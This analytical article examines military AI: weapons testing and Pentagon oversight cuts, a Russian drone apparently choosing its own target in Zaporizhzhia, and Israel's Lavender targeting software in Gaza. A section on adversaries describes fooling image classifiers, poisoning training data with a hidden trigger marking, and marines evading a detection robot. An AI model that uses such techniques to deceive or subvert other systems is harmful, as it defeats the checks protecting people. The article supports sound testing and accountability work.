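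Software updates can also weaken the evidence from the 3,000 trials, which tested an earlier version. Most of the results may still apply after a small change to ordinary code, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to any image. The trials that June involved GARCs with software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril, and results for one company's software are weak evidence about the other's. A navy that combined three kinds of boat with three control programs and updated each program monthly could not run 3,000 trials on every combination.

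Testers can reduce the burden by running millions of simulated trials, testing components separately, or concentrating on the conditions most likely to cause failure. But simulation helps only if it reproduces the conditions that matter, and somebody has to check that against real trials. Commanders can also restrict a system to settings where testers have tried it, as Lewis recommends.

Pentagon policy only partly supports this kind of continuous testing. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared the department's test policies with leading practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. GAO found some of these practices in the policies for software and urgent purchases. The practices were largely missing from the policies for major weapons and for the "middle tier", a faster route for fielding new equipment,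 although these two routes account for most of the money spent buying weapon systems.

### When an enemy chooses the conditions

An enemy looks for differences from the test range that will make a system fail, whereas weather and geography differ only by chance. One method is to alter the images a camera captures. A classifier relies on statistical patterns that may differ from the features a person would notice, so an attacker who can study it, or a similar one, can work out which small changes to an image will change its output. Researchers have done this with printed patterns on real objects, but these work less reliably than changes to a digital file because distance, angle and light vary.

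Militaries used decoys long before AI. An inflatable tank can fool people as well as software, but software may flag hundreds of decoys faster than analysts can rule them out. False signals can mislead other sensors. A transmitter that imitates satellite navigation signals can make a boat calculate the wrong position, and a cheap radar emitter can attract a weapon that homes in on radar.

An enemy can also corrupt the training data, for example by slipping wrongly labelled pictures into a collection that developers take from the internet. The resulting model may perform normally except when a particular marking is present. Ordinary testing is poor at detecting this, because the fault does not appear in trials without the marking.

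A US military test showed that deceiving an AI system can take little technical skill. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), based on what Phil Root of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA told him. Engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on a group of marines who walked around it. On the seventh day, eight marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all succeeded because none of them looked like the walking people the system had learned to recognise. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

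The story is second-hand and concerns one small experiment. A newer model with more varied training might well recognise a pair of legs under a box. But the marines had no special knowledge of the software and still evaded it in several ways within a day. This is a strong argument for including inventive opponents in tests.

### Legal review and Directive 3000.09

Test results also matter to the lawyers who review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The duty applies from the study and development of a weapon to its adoption. The review does not cover who is responsible for a particular strike afterwards.

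Lawyers reviewing a boat that selects its own targets need to know how often it mistakes a ferry for a warship, in which waters and with which version of the software, whereas a review of a rifle can rely on stable facts about the bullet and its effects. An error rate measured in one bay may not apply to another, and a software update may call for a new review. It is also unclear whether software that only ranks targets counts as a means or method of warfare. The protocol sets no procedure and does not require states to publish their findings, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of weapons.

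The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, without saying what level is appropriate. Under the 2023 text, the Pentagon's policy and technology chiefs and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. The same group, with the acquisition chief in place of the technology chief, reviews it again before fielding.

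The directive calls for realistic tests against an opponent who adapts, and for new tests after changes to the system. This addresses the two main weaknesses of the 3/*n* calculation, at least in principle. Supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

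The directive does not cover unarmed craft. Manson writes that in 2025 Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on an unmanned vessel, so the directive would not have applied to the boats in the June trial, even though one of them was dangerous. A boat with a warhead counts as an autonomous weapon only if its software picks the ship to attack, and adding that ability may require no new hardware.

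### The cuts at the Pentagon's testing office

The US armed services test their own weapons, so they have a reason to be lenient with programmes they want to keep. For more than four decades, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is part of the Pentagon but independent of the services, has therefore overseen their operational tests. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian staff to 30 and to end contractor support within seven days. According to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025), he said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

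The order came only four weeks before the towboat capsized, and there is no evidence that it contributed to either accident. Its effect on later systems is the greater concern.

Sources differ on the office's size before the order. The 2025 article counted 82 civilians at work, the breakdown by department in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised posts, and Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives 126. All three put the number left after the order at 30. By January 2026 it had risen to 45. According to GAO, naval warfare, the area most relevant to the unmanned boats, went from 15 posts to 6 and then up to 8.

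The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Not all of the drop was due to the cuts, since some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to oversee, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staffing figures support their account, though they have an interest in giving it. GAO acknowledged that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes, and it identified no weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault as a result.

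Middle-tier programmes are a particular worry. The office's staff feared that the services could use this route to avoid tests that the law otherwise requires. Software-heavy systems seem likely to take it, because developers want to field them quickly and update them often. As of February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work.

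Hegseth defended the trade-off when he announced a wider reform of weapons buying in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He argues that troops are in danger while they wait years for a fully tested weapon. That can be true when the alternative is an old and inferior system. But a fault missed for lack of testing is also an operational risk, and without independent tests the department cannot easily know whether it has reduced the danger to troops or exposed them to new failures in combat.

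Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cuts "reckless and damaging". In an August 2026 letter, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) also objected to the loss of senior civilian posts, which had given the testing office more equal standing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. As of June 2026, the testing office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of middle-tier programmes.

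By the end of August the office had also removed its public test reports from its website. Readers now need a Pentagon access card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), although the law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. A defence official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This concern is plausible for future reports, but it is a weaker reason to remove old ones, which adversaries have had years to copy.

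## The Russian drone that chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia

Russia seems to have run some of its trials of autonomous weapons over an inhabited city. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. The blast killed Oleksii Svirin, 41, Roman Karpii, 48, and Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who had tried to run away. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), published in The New York Times on 24 August, Kramer reported that operators had sent the drone to that station and that its software then picked the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks. His sources were Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage.

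The drone was a Molniya, a cheap craft that resembles a model aeroplane. Civilian engineers and volunteers developed it in garage-like workshops, and the Russian state paid for mass production after it proved useful at the front. This history comes from *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

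### From launch to dive

Before launch, technicians load the drone's computer with a route, pictures of the ground along it, and a neural network that recognises certain kinds of object, such as propane tanks. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute described the Zaporizhzhia drone to Kramer as "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Simulated scenes can easily show a propane tank from every angle, but they may lack the rust, shadows and clutter of a real forecourt.

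The drone has to determine its position in flight without satellite navigation. If it relied only on a compass and its airspeed, a two-degree error in its course would put it about 700 metres off after 20 kilometres. The computer therefore compares the camera's images with the stored pictures, finds a matching river bend or road junction, and corrects the drone's position. *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control*, published by the Ukrainian government platform UNITED24 Media, describes another Russian model that carries more than 100 gigabytes of such pictures.

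Near the station, the network examines each video frame and scores anything that resembles a known class. The developers have to decide how high a score must be before the drone attacks. If the drone searched for a minute at ten frames a second, and one frame in 300 produced a false match, there would be two false matches in the 600 frames. Requiring the same match in several consecutive frames removes most random errors, but it does not help with a water tank that looks like a propane tank from every side.

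Once the software has selected an object, it steers the drone to keep that object in the centre of the picture until impact. The drone of 6 July failed to fly round a building, which is a separate task from recognising a tank. A network trained only on tanks and pumps would also have had no category for the people standing near them.

People in Zaporizhzhia now put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. This may work for a while, like the marines' cardboard box. But Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, expects the Russians to find the system's errors and correct them.

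### Why jamming pushes both armies towards autonomy

Pilots fly most small attack drones by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal's strength falls with the square of the distance. If a drone is 10 kilometres from its pilot and 500 metres from a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, the noise reaching the drone is 400 times stronger than the pilot's commands. The link is therefore weakest near the target, when the pilot most needs it. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* put the number of jammers along the front in the tens of thousands.

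The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack on a Russian drone team in warehouses near Borysivka, a village on the border. A Ukrainian pilot had failed twice with ordinary drones. Another pilot, Lipa, then used a Bumblebee, a drone from a company led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. He selected the target and pressed a button, and the software took over. Digi24's *„Viespile” și „Bondarii” ucigași care au speriat Kremlinul*, a Romanian summary of the article, recounts that Lipa then lost contact with the drone, but it corrected its course and hit the building. It remained unclear whether the explosion hurt anyone inside.

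This kind of guidance solves only the last part of the problem, because the pilot's video link has to keep working until he has found a target. A drone that finds its own target needs no link, so the enemy has no radio signal to detect or trace back to the pilot, who has become a prime target in this war. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which no jammer can block, but the cable limits how far they can fly.

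The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* concluded in 2025 that drones with machine vision still needed people to tell targets apart. If the Ukrainian account of 6 July is right, Russia has since overcome this limit for at least a few simple objects.

### Following a target and choosing one

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the more common kind of AI drone. In a field outside Kyiv, a pilot steered the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units already use, towards an old car that a colleague was driving. He selected the car on his monitor, and a red flash showed that the software had locked on. He then let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. The software can steer for the last 500 metres, which soldiers call the "last mile".

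| Type of drone | Who picks the object | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted | The pilot, during the flight | The attack usually fails |
| Sent to coordinates | A planner, before launch | It still flies to the same point, whatever is there |
| Last-mile guidance | The pilot, during the flight | It still attacks the object the pilot picked |
| Self-targeting | The software, from classes loaded before launch | It needs no link |

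Last-mile guidance already reduces human control. At 100 kilometres an hour, the final 500 metres take 18 seconds, and a pilot who has lost contact, as Lipa had, cannot call off the attack if a civilian appears. But a person has still looked at that particular object and decided to destroy it, which nobody did on 6 July, according to the Ukrainian account.

However, people chose to attack the petrol station, a civilian site in a city, so the headline overstates AI's role by claiming that it guided the drone "entirely". Software may explain why the drone headed for one object rather than another, but not why people were attacking petrol stations. Russian forces had attacked such sites before they had this software. Militarnyi's *Enemy FPV Drone Attacks Civilian Facility in Zaporizhzhia* (2025) reports that in April 2025 an FPV drone, a type that a pilot normally steers through its camera,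 struck the gas module of a filling station in the city.

### What the wreckage can prove

The evidence that no pilot steered the drone is good. Investigators found no antennas on drones of this type. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of Kramer's report, mentions that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Some caution is warranted because Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine’s electronic warfare* described an earlier Russian model that operators controlled over mobile phone networks, where its signals would be harder to pick out. But that model also needed an antenna, and the investigators had nearly intact drones to search. A missing antenna does not prove that software chose the target, as Rzeczpospolita points out, because a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need one either.

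The computer is the only item an outside party has confirmed. Ukrainian officials showed reporters two drones that had failed to explode. The reporters photographed the module inside, and Nvidia, the American chip company, identified it as its Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is good evidence of machine vision but weaker evidence that the drone picked its own target, because the same hardware can run last-mile guidance. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* compared a system based on the Jetson Orin to a self-guiding warhead.

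The most important evidence is the drone's code. Ukrainian officials said that the module was not encrypted and contained terrain images and code showing which types of object the drone was to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. A drone that searches for a class of object with no link to an operator must pick the individual object itself. But a planner may instead have marked one particular tank on a satellite picture, leaving the network only to correct the last few metres of the flight. An independent laboratory could test this by running the recovered software on footage of the station, but Kramer's account of the code relies on what the officials told him.

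It is also unclear how much of the evidence came from the drone that killed the three people. Meduza notes that that drone's wreckage does not appear in the Times article, and The Insider, another independent Russian outlet, writes that experts found the modules in other drones. Drones of the same type used in the same campaign probably carry similar software, but this is an inference.

The investigators all work for Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and wants tighter controls on the chips that reach Russian forces. However, they did not invent the claim to explain these deaths. Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported three days before the strike that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had warned of autonomous Molniyas in the area. Russia has not offered a competing account, and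 it had not publicly acknowledged the attack when Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* appeared in August.

The drone therefore very likely had no pilot, and its software had probably selected the object it was flying towards. It is a reasonable guess that this object was the propane tanks, but the drone hit a wall before it reached anything.

### Earlier claims and the Kargu-2

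Bondar told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with a self-targeting system. The word "documented" matters because her CSIS report describes another Russian drone, the V2U, as "likely" fully autonomous and says that Russia kept using it "despite resulting civilian casualties". Those casualties may have been injuries, or deaths that nobody could trace to a particular drone. The report's judgement about the V2U also relies on Ukrainian technical analysis, so it does not independently support the account of 6 July.

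Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a rival claim, from a report published on 10 June, that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian troops near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. The journal treats the report as unconfirmed.

An older case shows how such claims can go beyond the evidence. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government had pursued General Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops the year before. The panel wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and remotely engaged those troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. The panel said the weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

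The panel described what the Kargu-2 could do, but did not establish that one had attacked in autonomous mode in Libya or killed anybody. The word "or" left open which weapons had hit the convoys, and "remotely engaged" could mean that a person was at the controls. Many news outlets nevertheless presented the incident as the first time a machine had killed people on its own. The head of STM, the manufacturer, later said that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, although the company had an obvious interest in saying this.

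The evidence from Zaporizhzhia is much better, because it includes named victims, a date, recovered drones and a description of the code. But outsiders face a similar difficulty, because it is easier to examine what this type of drone can do than to establish what one of them did in its last few seconds.

### How good are the hit rates?

The practical case for AI guidance is that more drones reach their targets. The most cited figures come from Bondar's earlier CSIS report on Ukraine's autonomous systems, published in March 2025. She put the success rate of drones at 10 to 20 per cent without AI guidance and about 70 to 80 per cent with it. She also wrote that one or two drones could often do a job that had taken eight or nine.

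The two claims are consistent. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a crew needs an average of 1/*p* drones per hit, which is five to ten drones at the lower rates and fewer than two at the higher ones. But the second claim may only restate the first, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

The improvement is plausible, since jamming defeats so many ordinary drones, but the data are weak. Bondar gives broad ranges rather than counts of flights by target type and level of jamming. With a difference this large, even fifty flights of each type of drone would be enough to rule out chance, but bias is a harder problem. Crews may save their expensive drones for clear targets and skilled pilots, which would inflate the gain, or for the most heavily jammed areas, which would hide part of it. Manufacturers' claims are even less useful. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company makes the Lupynis,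 told NPR that an advantage in capability "can make you 10,000 times more effective", but offered no data. The maker of the Bumblebee counted more than 1,000 combat missions, a figure that doesn't show how many drones hit their targets.

Even if the CSIS figures are accurate, they mostly support the case for last-mile guidance. A person picks the target for most of the drones in use, and the figures measure how often drones reach their targets, not how often software picks the right one. If a self-targeting drone misidentified a school bus as an army truck and struck it, a tally of impacts would count that as a hit.

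Some experts argue that the law should one day require AI in weapons, because a drone with a camera, unlike an artillery shell, can change course before impact. That is an advantage if developers train the software to recognise civilians and break off an attack, but the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three bystanders even though it had a camera.

### A computer that costs a few hundred dollars

A Jetson Orin module costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia says it sells the module to students, developers and start-ups, does not sell it in Russia, and cannot track it after a sale. It is widely available from resellers. On 12 August Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding one in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M, with markings that dated the module to March 2025, long after the West had restricted such exports.

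Bondar's report on Russia examined 705 components relevant to AI from Russian unmanned systems. American companies had made 57 per cent of the processors and 69 per cent of the memory, while Chinese companies had made less than 9 per cent of all the parts. The Insider cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China. The two figures for China are compatible because parts made by companies from other countries can still reach Russia through China.

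Export controls can make these computers more expensive and slower to obtain, but they are unlikely to keep a hobbyist product away from a state or a well-organised armed group. Obtaining the chip is also easier than collecting images, training the network, connecting it to the flight controls and testing the result. Training software to recognise a fuel tank, which is large, stationary and much the same everywhere, takes far less work than training it to tell a fighter from a farmer. The founder of the Ukrainian company X-Drone says that its software can already find and strike oil tanks without a pilot. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until this summer, told the Times that Ukraine had tested self-targeting systems in occupied Crimea against fuel depots and military equipment, with no civilian deaths. Cheap autonomy will probably spread first in this crude form, with software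 that can find an object but cannot identify the people near it.

In a Washington Post interview, which Prensa Libre published in Spanish as *Exministro de Defensa de Ucrania afirma que los robots con IA son*, Fedorov said his greatest worry was Russia building fully autonomous drones without communication links. He wants Ukraine to build them first and then dictate the rules. His urgency is understandable, since Ukraine is fighting for its survival. But he also said the first deployments would be practically irreversible, and if so, rules written afterwards will have much less effect.

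### The British debate on dropping human choice

Countries that are not at war are following the same reasoning. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that British defence officials were considering whether to lift the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official told the Financial Times that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Other NATO members are discussing similar changes.

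Britain's written policy is looser than this description suggests. A policy paper of June 2022 calls for "context appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. When a member of the House of Lords asked that year how officers were to interpret the phrase, the minister, Baroness Goldie, replied that officials were still exploring how to put the policy into practice (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022). *Killing By Code*, a briefing by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, calls the wording "vague to the point of meaninglessness". Ministers could therefore allow a weapon to choose among objects in a defined area without changing the policy's wording, by deciding that this much human involvement suits the context.

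Other UK government decisions seem to favour speed. In *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, Drone Wars UK describes a new £100 million taskforce for military AI that ministers have exempted from standard financial and procedural controls. The defence ministry has also replaced its AI ethics panel with a group of expert advisers.

The official's remark about adversaries is probably true, but it does not show that Britain would gain by copying them. Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention* quotes another senior British military official saying machines are "already hunting humans" in Ukraine. But the drone in Zaporizhzhia was apparently looking for propane tanks, and the report from Chasiv Yar is unconfirmed. The hit rates from Ukraine are mostly for drones whose pilots chose the target, so they support last-mile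 guidance, which Britain could adopt while still having humans choose the targets.

The case for dropping the requirement is stronger where no link can survive and the target is unmistakably military, such as an air defence radar far behind enemy lines. Israel's Harpy has long attacked radars in this way. An exception for such targets would be much narrower than a general permission and would resemble some limits states have proposed in Geneva.

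Britain would also need to check whether its software was choosing targets well. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, ministers could count how many drones reached a target but would not know how often it was the wrong one.

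## Software that marked people as targets in Gaza

If the Ukrainian account is right, nobody approved the specific target that the drone attacked in Zaporizhzhia. In Gaza, Israeli officers approved the strikes, so the software they used counts as decision support. The dispute is about how much the officers checked before approving the strikes.

The war began after a Hamas-led attack on Israel killed around 1,200 people on 7 October 2023. More than 73,000 Palestinians have died in Gaza since then, according to WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026). Most public knowledge of the software comes from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, especially its reporter Yuval Abraham. His sources are anonymous members of Israeli intelligence. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject his central claims.

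### What the three systems reportedly do

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, who described a system that processes huge amounts of data and recommends sites to bomb, including the homes of suspected fighters. The IDF's spokesperson said that month that the system used automatic tools to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had earlier said that an AI-based unit generated 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, whereas the army had once produced 50 a year in Gaza. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) cautions that these figures count targets proposed, not targets bombed.

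Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, relied on six intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to find targets. According to the full text in the AI Incident Database, the Lavender software gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Developers feed it data about known members, and it learns which characteristics those members share and looks for them in everyone else. Commanders then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

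Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, and Taylor Kate Woodcock, a lawyer, published an analysis of Lavender in June 2026. In an interview, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), Rehak says Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, in which the training data contain some confirmed militants and many people whose status nobody has established. If he is right, the developers had no set of confirmed civilians they could use to measure how often the software flagged civilians.

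The exact inputs are secret. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests some signs that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war, people lose phones, lend them to relatives and flee their homes, so some of these signs become common among civilians just when the army most wants to use them.

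"Where's Daddy?" tracks people officers have already marked and sends an alert when one of them enters his family's home. An officer then marks the house for bombing. The officers told Abraham that the army preferred to attack suspected members at home, usually at night, because they were easier to locate there. They agreed with the IDF that Hamas hides fighters and equipment among civilians, but said most of the homes they bombed had no military activity inside.

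### The officers' claims and the military's denial

The IDF responded to Abraham's report in statements to +972 and to The Guardian, which published the claims at the same time as +972. Four of the claims have attracted the most attention, and some of them come from fewer witnesses than others.

| Claim | Who made it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | It has no such list of people to kill |
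| About 10 per cent of them were wrongly marked | Officers describing an internal check | It uses no AI that identifies terrorists |
| An officer reviewed each target for about 20 seconds | One officer, about his own work | Analysts must examine every target independently |
| Up to 15 or 20 civilians could die for each junior member | Two officers, who gave different limits | Commanders assess each strike individually |

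In its statement to The Guardian, the IDF says the supposed system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and keeping information about members of armed groups up to date. It says that appearing in the database does not make someone eligible for attack. An analyst must verify that the person meets the definition of a lawful target under international law and the further restrictions in the IDF's directives. Commanders then weigh the military advantage against the expected civilian harm, based on what they know before the strike, and choose a munition after considering the building and its surroundings. The IDF says most of the munitions are precision-guided, but three of the officers Abraham interviewed said the army used only unguided bombs against junior members. The IDF adds that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets and that its legal policy did not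 change during the war. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. An IDF spokesman quoted by UPI compared the database to those of other militaries.

*Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, points out that the IDF's and the officers' accounts partly agree. In both, software brings information together and people act on it, so the main question is what vetting the information gets. Much of the IDF's statement describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, so both could be true if units ignored the directives.

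The two accounts contradict each other on whether the army has software that predicts who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold, but stressed that people made the final decisions. The lecture makes the IDF's broad denial hard to accept, although he did not name Lavender and was talking about the fighting of 2021.

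### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later reporting has added detail, but little of it is independent of Abraham. In the +972 Magazine podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, he says that The New York Times later confirmed the limit of 20 civilians, which is valuable because it is a different newsroom. The podcast also mentions an Israeli intelligence database implying that 83 per cent of Gaza's dead were civilians. The IDF rejected an August 2025 Guardian analysis that gave this figure, according to Ajker Patrika's *গাজায় খেয়াল–খুশি মতো গুলি করেছে ইসরায়েলিরা, ফিলিস্তিনিদেরই বানাত মানবঢাল*. The figure covers deaths caused by ground troops as well as air strikes, so even if it is right, it does not show how much harm the software did.

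In September 2026 Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, the military term for civilian deaths and destruction that accompany an attack. They interviewed 24 anonymous Israeli soldiers and intelligence staff. The film builds on investigations published between 2023 and 2025, according to Anews' *Oscar-winning directors NAZA reveals secret Israeli military systems behind Gaza killings* (2026). In their essay, Los Tiempos' *NAZA* (2026), the directors write that they published some of the testimony almost at once. The 24 may therefore include some of the six officers who spoke to Abraham for the 2024 report, so adding the two numbers could count some people twice.

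The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for lacking independent verification and for giving the IDF no chance to respond beforehand. It also notes that the 24 interviewees discuss different subjects, so not every claim has the support of all 24. Only one, for example, says that the military expected a planned strike on a single Hamas operative to kill 500 civilians. Abraham says in the podcast that he wants at least three sources, often four or five, when testimony is his only evidence. The 20-second review, the most quoted detail of his 2024 report, does not meet that standard, although other officers described a very brief check.

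Another objection, made in the Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, is that most of the witnesses were intelligence officers, who prepare assessments but do not make the final decision to strike. An officer who spent 20 seconds on a name might not know about later checks. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the participants included people involved in final authorisation.

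Abraham's sources also disagree about dates. They said the army approved routine reliance on Lavender about two weeks into the war, but one of them said the mass bombing of junior members had stopped by then, mainly to save bombs. Another said that a few weeks into the war, "Where's Daddy?" was tracking everyone Lavender had marked. It is therefore unclear how many strikes began with a Lavender score.

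### How many people would be wrongly marked?

If Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the 37,000 people it marked, 3,700 of them belonged to neither armed wing. Nobody has published how many of the people marked were attacked, so this figure is not a death toll.

According to the officers, the 10 per cent came from a manual check of several hundred randomly chosen targets. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error was about 3.4 percentage points, and the number wrongly marked could have been between about 2,400 and 5,000. The definition of "wrong" matters more than the margin of error, because the check established whether someone was affiliated with Hamas, which also runs a government. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the checkers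 used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly marked.

If 90 per cent of the markings were right, Lavender correctly marked 33,300 members of the two armed wings, but Israel estimated that Hamas had only about 30,000 members in Gaza. Islamic Jihad's fighters could account for the difference, but so could a low estimate or a definition of membership that included civilians.

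The reported error rate is a share of the people marked. A developer might instead measure the share of fighters a system catches and the share of other people it wrongly flags, which can sound much better. Take a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 people, of whom 30,000 are fighters, and a system that catches 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It marks 27,000 fighters and 9,700 other people, so about 26 per cent of the 36,700 people it marks are not fighters. The share is this high because, as with the rocket-launcher trucks, the innocent group is much larger, here by about 32 to one. These figures are invented, so although the total is close to the 37,000 reported for Lavender, they do not show its error rate.

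Suppose commanders in the same example lower the threshold, so that the system catches 95 per cent of the fighters but flags 3 per cent of the others. It now marks 57,600 people, about half of whom are not fighters. Of the 20,900 people added to the list, only 1,500 are fighters. B., the senior officer who described the 20-second review, told Abraham that the army lowered Lavender's threshold on days when it ran short of targets, and that the software then marked police officers and civil defence workers. A check at the old threshold would give little information about the accuracy of those results.

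### Approval in twenty seconds

B. said he spent his 20 seconds making sure the target was a man, often by listening to a voice. The armed wings have no women, so a woman's voice meant the software had made a mistake. The check could not detect what he described as the most common error, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, an older brother or another man. He did dozens of these reviews a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

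Human approval protects people only if the reviewer has enough time and evidence to disagree with the software. The officers said nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence or to ask why Lavender had chosen someone. They describe a simpler problem than the automation bias that researchers study in experiments, because their superiors had decided that checking was unnecessary.

One officer defended that decision by saying that wartime leaves no time to investigate every junior militant. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. If each review took an hour, 100 analysts working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. That is a long time in a war, and some of the information would be out of date by the end, but an army whose target division had hundreds of staff could still do it, especially if it attacked fewer people. On the officers' account, then, the short review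 was a choice about how to use analysts' time.

### Errors, permissive rules and pressure for targets

Better software would have prevented only some of the deaths the officers described. One officer gave the example of a house containing one Hamas member and ten civilians, mostly women and children. Suppose an army bombs 100 such houses, killing everyone inside, and has misidentified the target in ten of them. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians, including the ten men wrongly marked as targets. A perfect classifier would have saved the 110 people in the ten wrongly chosen houses. The other 900 civilians would still have died, because commanders decided that killing one junior member at home was worth ten civilian lives.

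People set the rules that led to that decision. Before this war, officers said, the army attacked only senior commanders in their family homes and allowed no civilian deaths when it targeted low-ranking members. After 7 October it made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target regardless of rank. B. recalled that the limit on civilian deaths dropped from 15 to five after about a week, which made attacks much harder because an officer could not bomb a house while the whole family was there. The limit later rose again. For comparison, an American general who helped direct the campaign against Islamic State told a US magazine that his limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission.

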